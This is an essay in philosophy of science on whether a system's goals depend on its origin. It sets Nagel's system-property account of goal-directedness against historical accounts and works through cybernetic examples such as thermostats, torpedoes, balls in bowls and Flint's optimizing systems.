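# Whether a system can have goals regardless of how it came to exist

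## What it means to have a goal, and why origin might matter

A system is goal-directed, in the sense common to philosophy and biology, when it tends to reach or keep a certain state by adjusting to circumstances. The human body, for example, keeps the head and trunk near 37 °C. According to the medical review *Perioperative Hypothermia*, this temperature drifts by about 1 °C with the daily rhythm and the menstrual cycle, and otherwise stays within a few tenths of a degree. In the cold, the blood vessels of the skin narrow and the muscles shiver; shivering and exercise can raise heat production to 600 per cent above its resting rate. In the heat, the vessels widen and sweat carries heat away. Biologists call a steady temperature the goal of these responses without supposing that the muscles want anything.

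Over many generations, natural selection favoured animals that kept their temperature steady, which explains in outline how the body came to regulate its own. There is no agreement on what makes this regulation goal-directed. Some philosophers and scientists hold that the present adjustments are enough, and that a body which made them would have the goal whatever had produced it. Others hold that the history of selection is part of what makes 37 °C a goal, rather than just the temperature at which the body happens to settle.

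Some properties depend on how a thing came to exist, and others don't. A banknote is genuine only if the right authority issued it, so even a perfect copy is a forgery. A steel ball is round however it was made. People who include origin in the definition of a goal think having a goal is like being a genuine banknote in this respect, while their opponents think it is like being round.

How an observer can tell that something has a goal is a separate question from what it means to have one. Ernest Nagel, the American philosopher whose writings of 1961 and 1977 shaped much of the modern debate, objected that one rival account relies on an inner program nobody can observe. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that Nagel confused what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. Similarly, an organ's evolutionary history may be excellent evidence of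 what the organ does for the animal without being part of what it means to have a goal.

### Goals and functions

A goal belongs to a system or its behaviour, whereas a function belongs to a part or trait and is what that part or trait is for. As Tugby (2024) points out in *Teleology*, coat pegs have a function, but they are far too simple to pursue anything. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

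Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can check with lamps, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but accepts the distinction between goal and function. The animals respond to light, but selection favoured that response because of something else that varies with light.

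Nagel defined functions in terms of goals. On his account, an item has a function only within a system that already has a goal, and its function is what it contributes to that goal. Tugby defends a view of this kind. If this view is right, a theory of functions cannot also explain what goals are, because it presupposes them. This matters for the question of origin because the best-developed historical theories are theories of function. Anyone who wants to extend them from the function of a heart to the goals of a whole animal needs to justify doing so.

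### The two accounts

Nagel called his position the system-property view. On this view, whether a system is goal-directed depends only on its present organization and behaviour. It is goal-directed if its parts are arranged so that it reaches or keeps a certain state across a range of conditions, whether evolution, an engineer or luck arranged them.

A goal-directed system has two characteristic features, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. For example, a person's body returns to about 37 °C after a walk in the snow or an hour in a sauna. Persistence means that the system compensates for disturbances so that it still reaches the outcome. The body shivers more, for instance, if a cold wind picks up while it is warming up after the walk.

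Nagel also gave a more formal version, which Tugby sets out. Let *S* be a system with parts *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, each of which can be in various states, and let *G* be a state of *S*. Suppose that *S* is in *G*, and that one part changes in a way that would take *S* out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel called this a primary variation. *S* is directed towards *G* if the other parts then change so that *S* later returns to *G*, or is on its way there. A further variable for the surroundings accounts for disturbances from outside. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* borrows an example from Nagel, in which water makes up about 90 per cent of a mammal's blood. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles change how fast they release water into it, which brings the proportion back to about 90 per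 cent.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, since a system may compensate for many primary variations or only a few. *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* (Nahas and Sachs, 2023) describes two measures of it that the biologist Daniel McShea and his co-author Lee have proposed. Persistence is how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity depends on how much longer the system's path becomes, on average, when it starts further from the goal. An experimenter could apply both measures without knowing anything about the system's past.

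People who agree that origin is irrelevant still disagree about what a goal requires beyond this tendency. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines goal-directedness as the tendency of self-maintaining organizations to maintain, recover or generate the conditions that keep them viable. Okasha thinks the most promising common feature is an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. Body temperature is an awkward case for his proposal. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* explains that the body has several separate control loops, which switch on at different temperatures. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a 2026 review, warns that the term "set point" is misleading if it suggests one fixed target. The loops balance at roughly 37 °C, but that figure may not be stored anywhere in the body. Okasha leaves open whether inner representations will cover physiological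 processes.

On the historical, or etiological, account, a thing's purpose depends on how it came to exist. For living things, the relevant history is usually natural selection. Sweating is for cooling because it cooled the ancestors of people now alive, and selection favoured them for it. Philosophers call such an effect a selected effect. The account appeals partly because selection supplies a standard by which an organ can malfunction. One drawback, as Tugby notes, is that having a function is no longer fully a "here-and-now" feature of the organ.

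Wright's 1973 formula is more general. The function of *X* is *Z* when *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* results from *X*'s being there. This fits chairs as well as hearts, since people make chairs because chairs are good to sit on. For artefacts, the relevant origin is design. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) describes how the whole debate has centred on the contrast between artefacts, which get their purposes from outside, and organisms, which seem to have purposes of their own.

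The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held, in Okasha's summary, that an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, guides every goal-directed process and encodes its goal. But any such program exists in the organism now, and a program with the same instructions and no evolutionary past would guide the same behaviour. One can therefore accept that goals need a program and still deny that the program must have evolved.

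### From Aristotle to "teleonomy"

The disagreement is old, and Dresow and Love (2023) trace its history in *Teleonomy*. Plato explained order in nature by a divine craftsman who imposed it from outside, whereas Aristotle explained the parts of animals by the animals' own needs. At the end of the eighteenth century, Kant described organisms as self-organized beings in which each part is both cause and effect of the others. Yet he treated purposes as a guide to inquiry and not as a constituent of nature, as Suppes (2012) recalls when discussing Nagel in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. In 1859 Darwin showed how natural selection could produce the appearance of design without a designer. Many readers concluded that he had put an end to teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, but when the botanist Asa Gray praised him for bringing science back to it, Darwin replied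 that the remark especially pleased him. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems, so that biologists could recognize goal-directedness without implying that goals themselves cause things to happen. Mayr adopted the word in 1961 and tied it to programs. In 1974 he restricted it to processes and behaviour, complaining that others had stretched it until it meant no more than adaptation. Pittendrigh, by contrast, considered organization itself goal-directed. The word became less popular after the 1970s, partly because philosophers had by then shown that explanation by natural selection is itself a legitimate kind of teleological explanation. Dresow and Love regard "teleonomy" as roughly a synonym for goal-directedness, and consider its boundaries unsettled.

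### Synchronic, relational, primitive

A synchronic property is one that a system has at a given time because of how it and its surroundings are at that time, including how it would respond if things changed. A glass on a shelf is fragile now, although only a blow would show it. Likewise, a sleeper in a comfortable bed may neither sweat nor shiver all night, but her body has the tendency to hold its temperature throughout. An observer has to wait, or pull off the blankets, to see the effects of a tendency that was already there.

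Nagel sometimes put his view as a counterfactual, saying that if the blood had received more or less water than it did, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have acted differently. The system-property account depends on this reading. If goal-directedness consisted in a record of past successes, it would be a historical property, though one with a shorter history than evolution by natural selection. A system's past behaviour is instead evidence of its tendency to adjust in this way.

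Two systems that are alike now, in surroundings that are also alike, therefore share all their synchronic properties, even if their pasts differ. On a synchronic account they must have the same goals, but on a historical account their goals may differ.

A synchronic property can depend on things outside the system. A relational property is one that a system has only together with something else, and people who call goals relational may mean any of three things. The mildest claim is that goals depend on the surroundings. In the field theory of McShea and his colleagues, a bacterium swims towards sugar because it sits in a larger field, the varying concentration of sugar in the water. Nahas and Sachs stress that on this theory the field explains the behaviour, not the bacterium's internal organization. The sugar is there now, so a goal that depends on it is both relational and synchronic.

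A much stronger claim is that goals depend on the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a paper about detecting goals in agents, including artificial ones, concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal, and argues that whether it meaningfully has one nearly always depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. Okasha raises a similar suspicion using examples from biology. A tadpole's growth into a frog and a salmon's return to its stream work in quite different ways, and they may have in common only that both strike people as purposeful.

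Bedau makes three objections to tying goals to human interests: there would have been no goals before people existed, undiscovered organisms would have none, and a marble doesn't gain a goal because somebody cares where it comes to rest. These are strong objections to the view that interest alone creates goals. But each relies on a judgment already made about which things have goals, and Okasha's doubt is about those judgments. If Okasha is right, there is no objective answer to whether a system has goals, which counts against both of the main accounts, the one based on a system's past and the one based on its present organization.

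Nagel's analysis begins by dividing a system from its environment, and the division is not always obvious. Some reptiles keep their temperature steady by moving between sun and shade, as *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* notes. We can treat the reptile as the system and the patches of sun as its environment, or treat the reptile and patches together as one system that regulates temperature. Whether the system has the goal may depend on which boundary we choose. Once someone has fixed the boundary, though, it is a matter of fact whether what lies inside it compensates for disturbances, so this choice alone does not make the goal depend on the observer.

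Descent from certain ancestors is also a relation, so Tugby calls selected functions extrinsic. But it is a relation to the past, so proving that goals depend on surroundings or boundaries would not show that they depend on origin.

Finally, some philosophers take goals to be primitive, meaning that goals cannot be defined by, or derived from, anything free of goals. Nagel disagreed, holding that statements about goals have equivalents in terms of parts, variables and compensating changes, and that the two differ in emphasis. Tugby also focuses on what systems are like now, but he rejects this reduction, partly because definitions by behaviour have trouble with goals that a system never reaches. He bases many cases of goal-directedness on powers, which are present properties of things and which, he argues, are already directed towards ends. A synchronic view can therefore be primitivist,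 but need not be. Reducing goals does not make them unreal, just as heat remained real after physicists explained it by the motion of molecules.

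## How feedback gives a thermostat and a homing torpedo their goals

Much of the modern case for Nagel's system-property view comes from engineering. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. They and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argued in a short 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, that some machines are purposeful in their own right. They defined the most interesting kind of purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system uses the difference between its present state and a reference state to reduce that difference. The paper became the founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication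 in animals and machines.

### The classes of behaviour

The 1943 paper describes every object from the outside, and its definitions don't refer to the object's materials or inner layout. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. Behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Rosenblueth and his co-authors concede that this definition is far too broad to be useful, so they divide behaviour into narrower and narrower classes.

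"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first distinguishes active from passive behavior. An object behaves actively when it supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone behaves passively because its energy came from the thrower. A soaring bird also behaves passively, because it uses energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defends the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink brings the glass to her mouth without choosing which muscles to contract, or in what order. She selects the purpose and the movements follow. The paper treats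 the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

Only some machines are purposeful. Makers design a roulette wheel to be random. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but it does not run towards a final condition. A soldier can aim a gun or fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun works. But reaching the target is part of how a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism works, and the paper describes such machines as intrinsically purposeful.

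Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Engineers use the word in two senses. In an amplifier with positive feedback, part of the output returns to the input and reinforces it. With negative feedback, an object's remaining error with respect to its goal controls what it does, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot it. Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side. When a ship is to the left, its propellers sound louder in the left microphone, and the difference turns the rudder to the left until the two sides match. If the ship changes course, the difference returns and the rudder moves again.

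A snake striking at a frog has no such guidance, because the strike ends too quickly for nerve impulses to travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to alter the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues count the strike as purposeful but reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Confusingly, they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas reconciles these statements by suggesting that a signal from the frog only triggers the strike, whereas in teleological behaviour signals continue to steer the movement.

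Teleological behaviour may also be predictive. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting both the target's path and the stone's.

According to the paper, teleology fell into discredit mainly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. The torpedo's rudder moves in response to sound that has already arrived, and any collision is an effect of the rudder's movements. A deterministic machine can therefore behave teleologically without a later event causing an earlier one.

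The theory also led to a medical hypothesis. A machine that corrects its course too strongly overshoots, receives an even stronger signal from the other side, and swings back further. Nahas recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum. When a patient with this tremor lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The 1943 paper proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test that idea, which counts in favour of feedback as a scientific concept. But the idea doesn't explain how a machine that always overshoots can have a goal it never reaches.

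### A thermostat worked through

The thermostat is an older example than the torpedo. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry discussed it in 1917, according to Nahas. Household thermostats usually switch a heater on and off, but the calculation is easier for a heater with a graded output. Suppose the heater gives 0.9 kW for every degree the room is below 20 °C, and the room loses 0.1 kW for every degree it is warmer than the air outside.

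It is 10 °C outside, and someone has let the room cool to 15 °C. The heater gives 4.5 kW and the room loses 0.5 kW, so the room warms up. At 19.5 °C the heater would give only 0.45 kW while the room lost 0.95 kW, so the room would cool down. The two flows balance at 19 °C, where each is 0.9 kW. In general, if *T* is the temperature of the room and *T*ₒ the temperature outside, the room settles when

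0.9 × (20 − *T*) = 0.1 × (*T* − *T*ₒ), which gives *T* = 18 + 0.1 × *T*ₒ.

If the temperature outside then drops to 0 °C, the room settles at 18 °C, where it gains and loses heat at 1.8 kW. The ten-degree drop outdoors cools the room by one degree, whereas an unheated room would eventually cool by ten.

When it is colder than 20 °C outside, the room never quite reaches 20 °C, because this heater produces heat only while the room is below that temperature. (Integral feedback, which responds to the error accumulated over time, can close the remaining gap.) The 20 °C target is still a fact about the device that an outsider could discover by warming the room with a stove and noting the temperature at which the heater stops.

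The calculation uses only two rates and a reference temperature, which are facts about the heater and the room as they are now. If the same parts had come together by accident, the room would settle at the same temperatures. This proves that the tendency to hold a temperature does not depend on origin. It does not prove the same of goals, because a defender of the historical account can accept the arithmetic and still deny that such a tendency is enough to count as a goal.

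### Sommerhoff and Braithwaite

Feedback is only one way for a system to compensate for changes. Two writers of the early 1950s looked for definitions that would not depend on the mechanism. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), defined a relation that he called directive correlation. It holds between a response *R* and a circumstance *E*, both at one time, with respect to a later outcome *G*. There must be some earlier variable *C*, and a range of values that *C* could have taken, such that

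- a change in *C* within that range changes both *R* and *E*, and
- every pair of *R* and *E* that results from the same value of *C* leads to *G*, while mismatched pairs do not.

In the heated room, let *C* be whether a cold front arrives at noon. *E* is the temperature outside that night, either 10 °C or 0 °C, and *R* is the heater's output, either 0.9 kW or 1.8 kW. *G* is a room temperature between 18 °C and 19 °C at dawn. The room would settle at these temperatures:

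| | Heater gives 0.9 kW | Heater gives 1.8 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C outside | 19 °C | 28 °C |
| 0 °C outside | 9 °C | 18 °C |

Only two of the pairs, 10 °C with 0.9 kW and 0 °C with 1.8 kW, lead to *G*, and the thermostat produces both. A heater stuck at 0.9 kW would also keep the room at 19 °C on the milder night, but it would fail Sommerhoff's condition because its output would have been the same if the cold front had come.

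The definition refers to the past only in that the disturbance, *C*, comes before *R* and *E*. It covers no more time than *C* takes to have its effects, so how the heater came to be in the room is irrelevant.

Directive correlation does not require feedback either. A heater could have a sensor on the outside wall and none in the room, and give 0.1 kW for every degree the outside air is below 20 °C. It would give 1 kW on the milder night and 2 kW on the colder one, keeping the room at exactly 20 °C on both, which is more accurate than the thermostat. But if someone left a window open and the room lost 0.2 kW per degree, the room with the outdoor sensor would fall to 10 °C on the colder night, while the room with the thermostat would fall only to about 16.4 °C. Feedback can compensate for a disturbance that no sensor detects directly, because it responds to the disturbance's effect on the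 room.

Under Sommerhoff's definition, both heaters are directed towards a warm room, though they cope with different disturbances. The definition also covers a gun that a predictor aims at an aircraft. The shell receives no signals from the aircraft after it is fired, so its flight is not teleological under the 1943 classification, and neither is the snake's strike. Sommerhoff's definition seems closer to what people usually mean by a goal, since hitting the aircraft is as much the aim of a gun crew as of a guided missile.

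The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite put the idea in terms of causal chains in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). A system's initial state and the conditions around it afterwards determine a chain of events. Braithwaite called the collection of all the sets of conditions that produce a chain ending in *G* the variancy. He called behaviour plastic when the variancy has more than one member, so that the system would reach *G* under more than one set of conditions. If *G* is again a room temperature between 18 °C and 19 °C, the variancy of the room with the thermostat includes every steady outside temperature from 0 °C to 10 °C. An unheated room ends in *G* only if the outside temperature is between 18 °C and 19 °C.

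Braithwaite's minimum is very easy to meet. The unheated room reaches *G* when it is 18.2 °C outside and also when it is 18.7 °C, so its variancy has more than one member too. The rooms differ in the width of the range, which is ten degrees for the heated room and one for the unheated room. A wide range is not enough by itself, because a ball released from anywhere on the side of a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables concerned to be independent of one another.

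### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 paper had made purpose far too common. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that by the paper's definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also noted that the paper uses the word "correlation" to define a goal without defining the word itself. In the ordinary sense, any two things in some mutual relation are correlated.

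His remark about still objects is a weak objection, because such an object supplies no energy, so its behaviour is passive and does not count as purposeful. The point about correlation is more serious, and Nahas reports two of Taylor's examples of it. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January reaches a final condition that coincides with the start of the year. A roulette wheel with a weight fixed to it will tend to stop in the same place. If such a correlation were enough, both the clock and the wheel would have become purposeful.

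Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950) with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They complained that he seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything, if not all of it, in their original paper. As a concession, Nahas explains, they revised their classification so that passive behaviour could also be purposeful, giving the swing of a compass needle and the weighted roulette as examples. They also insisted that purpose must be recognizable "from the nature of the act", without speculation about the structure of the thing that acts.

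The broken clock is not a counterexample to the narrower definition by feedback. If someone had set the clock ten minutes slow that evening, it would have stopped with its hands at ten to twelve, and nothing in it would have corrected the difference. It stopped at midnight by coincidence, as a single test from outside would show. The weighted wheel is harder to dismiss because it does stop at the same place after many different spins. Rosenblueth and Wiener kept their definition consistent by counting the wheel as purposeful, but their sense of "purpose" then also covers compass needles. Only the class of behaviour under feedback control is narrow enough to be interesting as an account of goals.

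Taylor then proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, possibly unconscious, that the behaviour will help bring it about. A torpedo has neither. But a desire is already directed at something, so his account assumes what Wiener and his colleagues were trying to explain.

He also doubted whether anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This seems wrong for the thermostat, since one can find the temperature at which the heater stops without knowing what anybody wants from it. The torpedo supports his doubt better. Most people would say that its goal is to hit a ship, partly because they know what navies want. During the war, Allied ships towed noise-makers, which drew acoustic torpedoes away from the ships. Judging by its behaviour, such a torpedo is directed towards the loudest noise of the right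 kind, whether or not a ship is making it.

### Whether the maker's intention fixes the goal

Perhaps a torpedo has no goals, and the only goals belong to the people who built and fired it. This idea is as old as the comparison between organisms and self-regulating machines. The Princeton psychologist Howard Warren held in 1916 that such machines have a purpose only insofar as somebody gives them one, as Nahas notes. The philosopher Hans Jonas later accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem compared machines to extra organs of the human body. A pulley clearly extends the person pulling the rope, but he thought people lost sight of this dependence once machines carried their own energy and could run unattended.

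A maker's intention is not enough to give a device a goal. Clockmakers have a purpose in making clocks, but a clock has no end state that it works to reach. A thermostat with a cut wire has none either, even though its designer meant it to keep the room warm. Wishing for a room at 22 °C also doesn't change the reference temperature. Somebody has to turn the dial, and a child who knocks it to 22 °C by mistake has the same effect on the room as an adult who sets it there on purpose.

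A device may pursue something other than what its maker intended. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, takes from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply the example of a weapon whose organization directs it to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Suppose an inventor builds a torpedo to seek warships, but a passing ferry is louder than any warship in the area. The torpedo turns towards the ferry, follows it round a headland and corrects for the current on the way. An observer who insisted that its goal was still a warship would keep predicting the wrong turns, and could predict the right ones by taking the goal to be the ferry's noise.

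This torpedo's function need not match its goal, any more than the plankton's does. The inventor's intention may well determine what the torpedo is for, and may be the only reason a torpedo that pursues ferries very efficiently counts as a defective weapon. But that doesn't mean the intention also determines which state the torpedo tends to reach.

The weapon example shows that a device's goal can differ from the one its maker had in mind. But the weapon did have a maker, so one could still hold that a device needs a designer to have any goal, even if the designer does not get to choose which. To test this claim, we need a device that nobody designed. Tugby writes that a system which came about by accident could "arguably" still be goal-directed, provided that it had the right organization. The caution is justified, because although a thermostat that came about by accident would behave exactly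 like a manufactured one, people who think that origin matters will answer that they meant more than behaviour when they spoke of goals.

According to Tugby, system-property theorists also reject the appeal to makers because it explains one purpose by another. Someone who intends to heat a room already has a goal. If every goal came from a maker's intention, the maker's own goals would need another maker, and so on without end. Intentions therefore cannot be the source of all goals.

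This argument works well against a general theory but much less well against a theory of artefacts alone. A historical theorist can say, without circularity, that natural selection gave engineers their purposes and that engineers passed some of these on to their machines. But goals then have two kinds of origin, selection and design, and the theorist has to say what the two have in common. Wright's formula, which covers both hearts and chairs, is one attempt to do this for functions.

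Nahas sides with Jonas. A borrowed purpose presupposes someone whose purpose is not borrowed, so not every purpose can be borrowed. But Rosenblueth and his colleagues deny that the torpedo's purpose is borrowed, and one needs a separate reason to say that it is. Jonas finds a reason in how people fail. A patient with purpose tremor who spills his water has failed because he wanted to drink. Jonas thinks cybernetics cannot make sense of such failure, since nothing matters to a machine that overshoots. Organisms, by contrast, keep themselves in existence by their own activity.

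If Jonas is right, thermostats and torpedoes have no goals. But his reason concerns what organisms are like and what they do, so it would apply equally to an organism with an unusual origin. In this respect he is closer than he may seem to the 1943 paper, where Rosenblueth and colleagues remark that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, "whether it be born of still another cat or synthesized in a laboratory".

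Perry's doubts about the thermostat come closer to requiring a history. He agreed that its response complements the change in its surroundings, but he saw no sense in saying that the response occurs *in order to* complement it. Nahas explains that Perry looked for this kind of purpose in animals that learn. An animal shut in a box tries one movement after another and keeps the one that opens the door. The movement is now a means to an end, because the animal selected it for its result. On this view a movement must have a past to be a means, though the relevant past is a few minutes of trial and error rather than the evolution of a species. Yet Perry also held that a standing propensity keeps the animal trying and determines what counts as success. The animal already has that propensity while it is still trying, so it can have the goal of escaping before any of its movements has worked.

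## Whether a ball settling in a bowl has a goal

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls down, overshoots the bottom a few times and comes to rest there. If someone nudges it, it rolls back. A pendulum pushed by a gust of wind also returns to rest. Both seem to meet Nagel's two criteria, plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone thinks that either has a goal. Bedau calls the task of finding a condition that excludes them the equilibrium problem.

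The historical account avoids attributing a goal to the ball, because natural selection never favoured balls for reaching the bottoms of bowls. If nothing in their present organization distinguishes a ball from a thermostat, then their histories seem to be what distinguishes them. Bedau quotes Nagel's admission that "goal-directed" would be a superfluous term if it applied to nearly every process.

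Feedback itself can be hard to recognize from outside. Wimsatt (1971), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that the concept had entered everyday vocabulary without receiving the critical attention it deserved. One reason for care is that an open system, which exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, can settle into a steady state without any feedback device. Take the heated room again, replace the heater with a thin wall, and suppose that the flat next door is always at 20 °C and that 0.9 kW passes through the wall for every degree of difference. The equation is the same as before, so the room settles at the same temperatures. Someone who had only a record of these temperatures could not tell whether the room had a thermostat or a warm neighbour. (The two would differ if the room became hotter than 20 °C, because the wall would then carry heat out.)

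### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. If a ball weighs 1 newton, the force pulling it down the slope is 0.17 newtons where the bowl slopes at 10° and 0.34 newtons where it slopes at 20°. Under the laws of mechanics, the ball's position determines the force that returns it, so the two are not independent. By contrast, a room at 15 °C is compatible with any heater output, since someone could disconnect the heater from its sensor and run it at full power or leave it off.

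Suppes, in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, thought this requirement reasonable. But a working thermostat connects the two variables. If disturbances and corrections had to be independent while the system was running, the condition would exclude every system that corrects disturbances reliably, including the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in the blood. After criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel revised the condition to set aside any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. When the governor is not attached to an engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Linking the two requires a particular arrangement of parts as well as the laws of nature.

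Bedau replies that the ball's return also depends on an arrangement of parts. If someone slices off the sides of the bowl, the ball no longer returns after a push. If someone insulates the thin wall, the temperature of the room no longer affects how much heat comes through it. The ball and the warm neighbour therefore meet the revised condition, as the thermostat does.

Bedau tries several other readings of the condition. If a goal-directed system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on it and the local temperature changes its length. If the system needs two independent forces that restore the goal, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. That version also seems too strict, since a torpedo that steers with a single rudder has only one means of correction. Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination would exclude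 the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds separately to the blood. The final reading requires that the link between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is extremely complicated, but it has no more of a goal than any other pendulum.

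Nagel's condition also makes goals depend on which regularities people accept as laws of nature. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, quotes Nagel's concession that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* reproduces a passage in which Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis in how systems are organized. This is awkward for anyone who holds that goals consist in present organization, because the organization of pendulums did not change when Newton published his laws.

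### Energy and foresight

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen proposes a different way to exclude the ball, by interpreting a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* defines an attractor as a region of a system's possible states that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller region of the same kind. The states from which the system ends up there form the attractor's basin. The system compensates for disturbances as long as they leave it within the same basin, which accounts for both plasticity and persistence.

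The words "far from equilibrium" are meant to exclude the ball. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021), which Heylighen wrote with two colleagues, contrasts a ball at rest in a pit with a goal state that takes a continuing supply of energy to reach and maintain. The ball needs no energy to stay at the bottom. The heated room needs 0.9 kW to stay at 19 °C while it is 10 °C outside, and it cools to 10 °C if the heater is off.

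This classifies the ball and the thermostat correctly, but the warm neighbour also supplies 0.9 kW continuously. Moving water likewise supplies energy continuously to the whirlpool over a bath drain, which may form again after someone stirs it. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* adds a requirement that may help, that the direction should come, or appear to come, from the system and not simply from an outside cause. It contrasts a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind. The thermostat has its own reference temperature, whereas the room with the thin wall gets its 20 °C from next door. However, the answer changes if we count both flats as one system, because the 20 °C then comes from inside it.

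The energy condition is also too strict if it applies to the goal state. A robot may have the goal of bringing a ball to the bottom of a valley, where the ball will stay without help. The robot uses energy to move the ball there, so Heylighen's condition works better as a requirement on the system pursuing the goal than on the goal state.

Another way to exclude the ball is to require foresight. The free energy principle, a mathematical theory of self-organizing systems, describes some systems as if they contained a model that predicts what they will sense. Such a system changes the model, or acts on its surroundings, so that the predictions fit better. A model has temporal depth if it covers the future results of different actions the system could take. One proposal based on the principle reserves the fullest kind of goal for systems with such models, which can plan for a future state that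 may never come about.

Neither a ball nor a thermostat has such a model, since the thermostat responds only to the present temperature. A heating controller that checks the weather forecast and starts the boiler at five, so that the house is warm by seven, has at least a little temporal depth. The criterion separates planners from everything else, so it groups the thermostat with the ball. It probably puts shivering there too, at least when shivering is only a response to cold that the body already senses. Temporal depth is useful for distinguishing kinds of goal, but requiring it for all goals is too strict if a system can be goal-directed merely by adjusting to keep a certain state.

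### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, does not try to exclude the ball. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. The definition applies to the whole physical system, so it doesn't require a separate agent.

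One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly changes it to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² equals 2. The first step changes the guess to 1.004. If someone overwrites the stored number with 3 mid-run, the next step changes it to 2.916, and the program still ends at about 1.414. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but a guess of −1 would lead to −1.414. The basin for the positive root has an edge at zero, much as a bowl has a rim.

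A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition, as does the room with the thermostat, but many other systems don't. If someone moves one of several billiard balls bouncing around a table, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite pushed out of its orbit does not return to it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water doesn't move into the bottle from a wider range of starting places, and a spilled drop will not go back.

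According to Flint, the ball differs from more impressive systems in its robustness, by which he means how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand and how large they can be. The ball recovers from changes in its position or speed, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. Adding a robot to lift the ball over the barrier lets the system withstand more disturbances. Flint sees a continuous gradient from the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot. But the robot also introduces a weakness, because changing a single bit of its memory could disable it.

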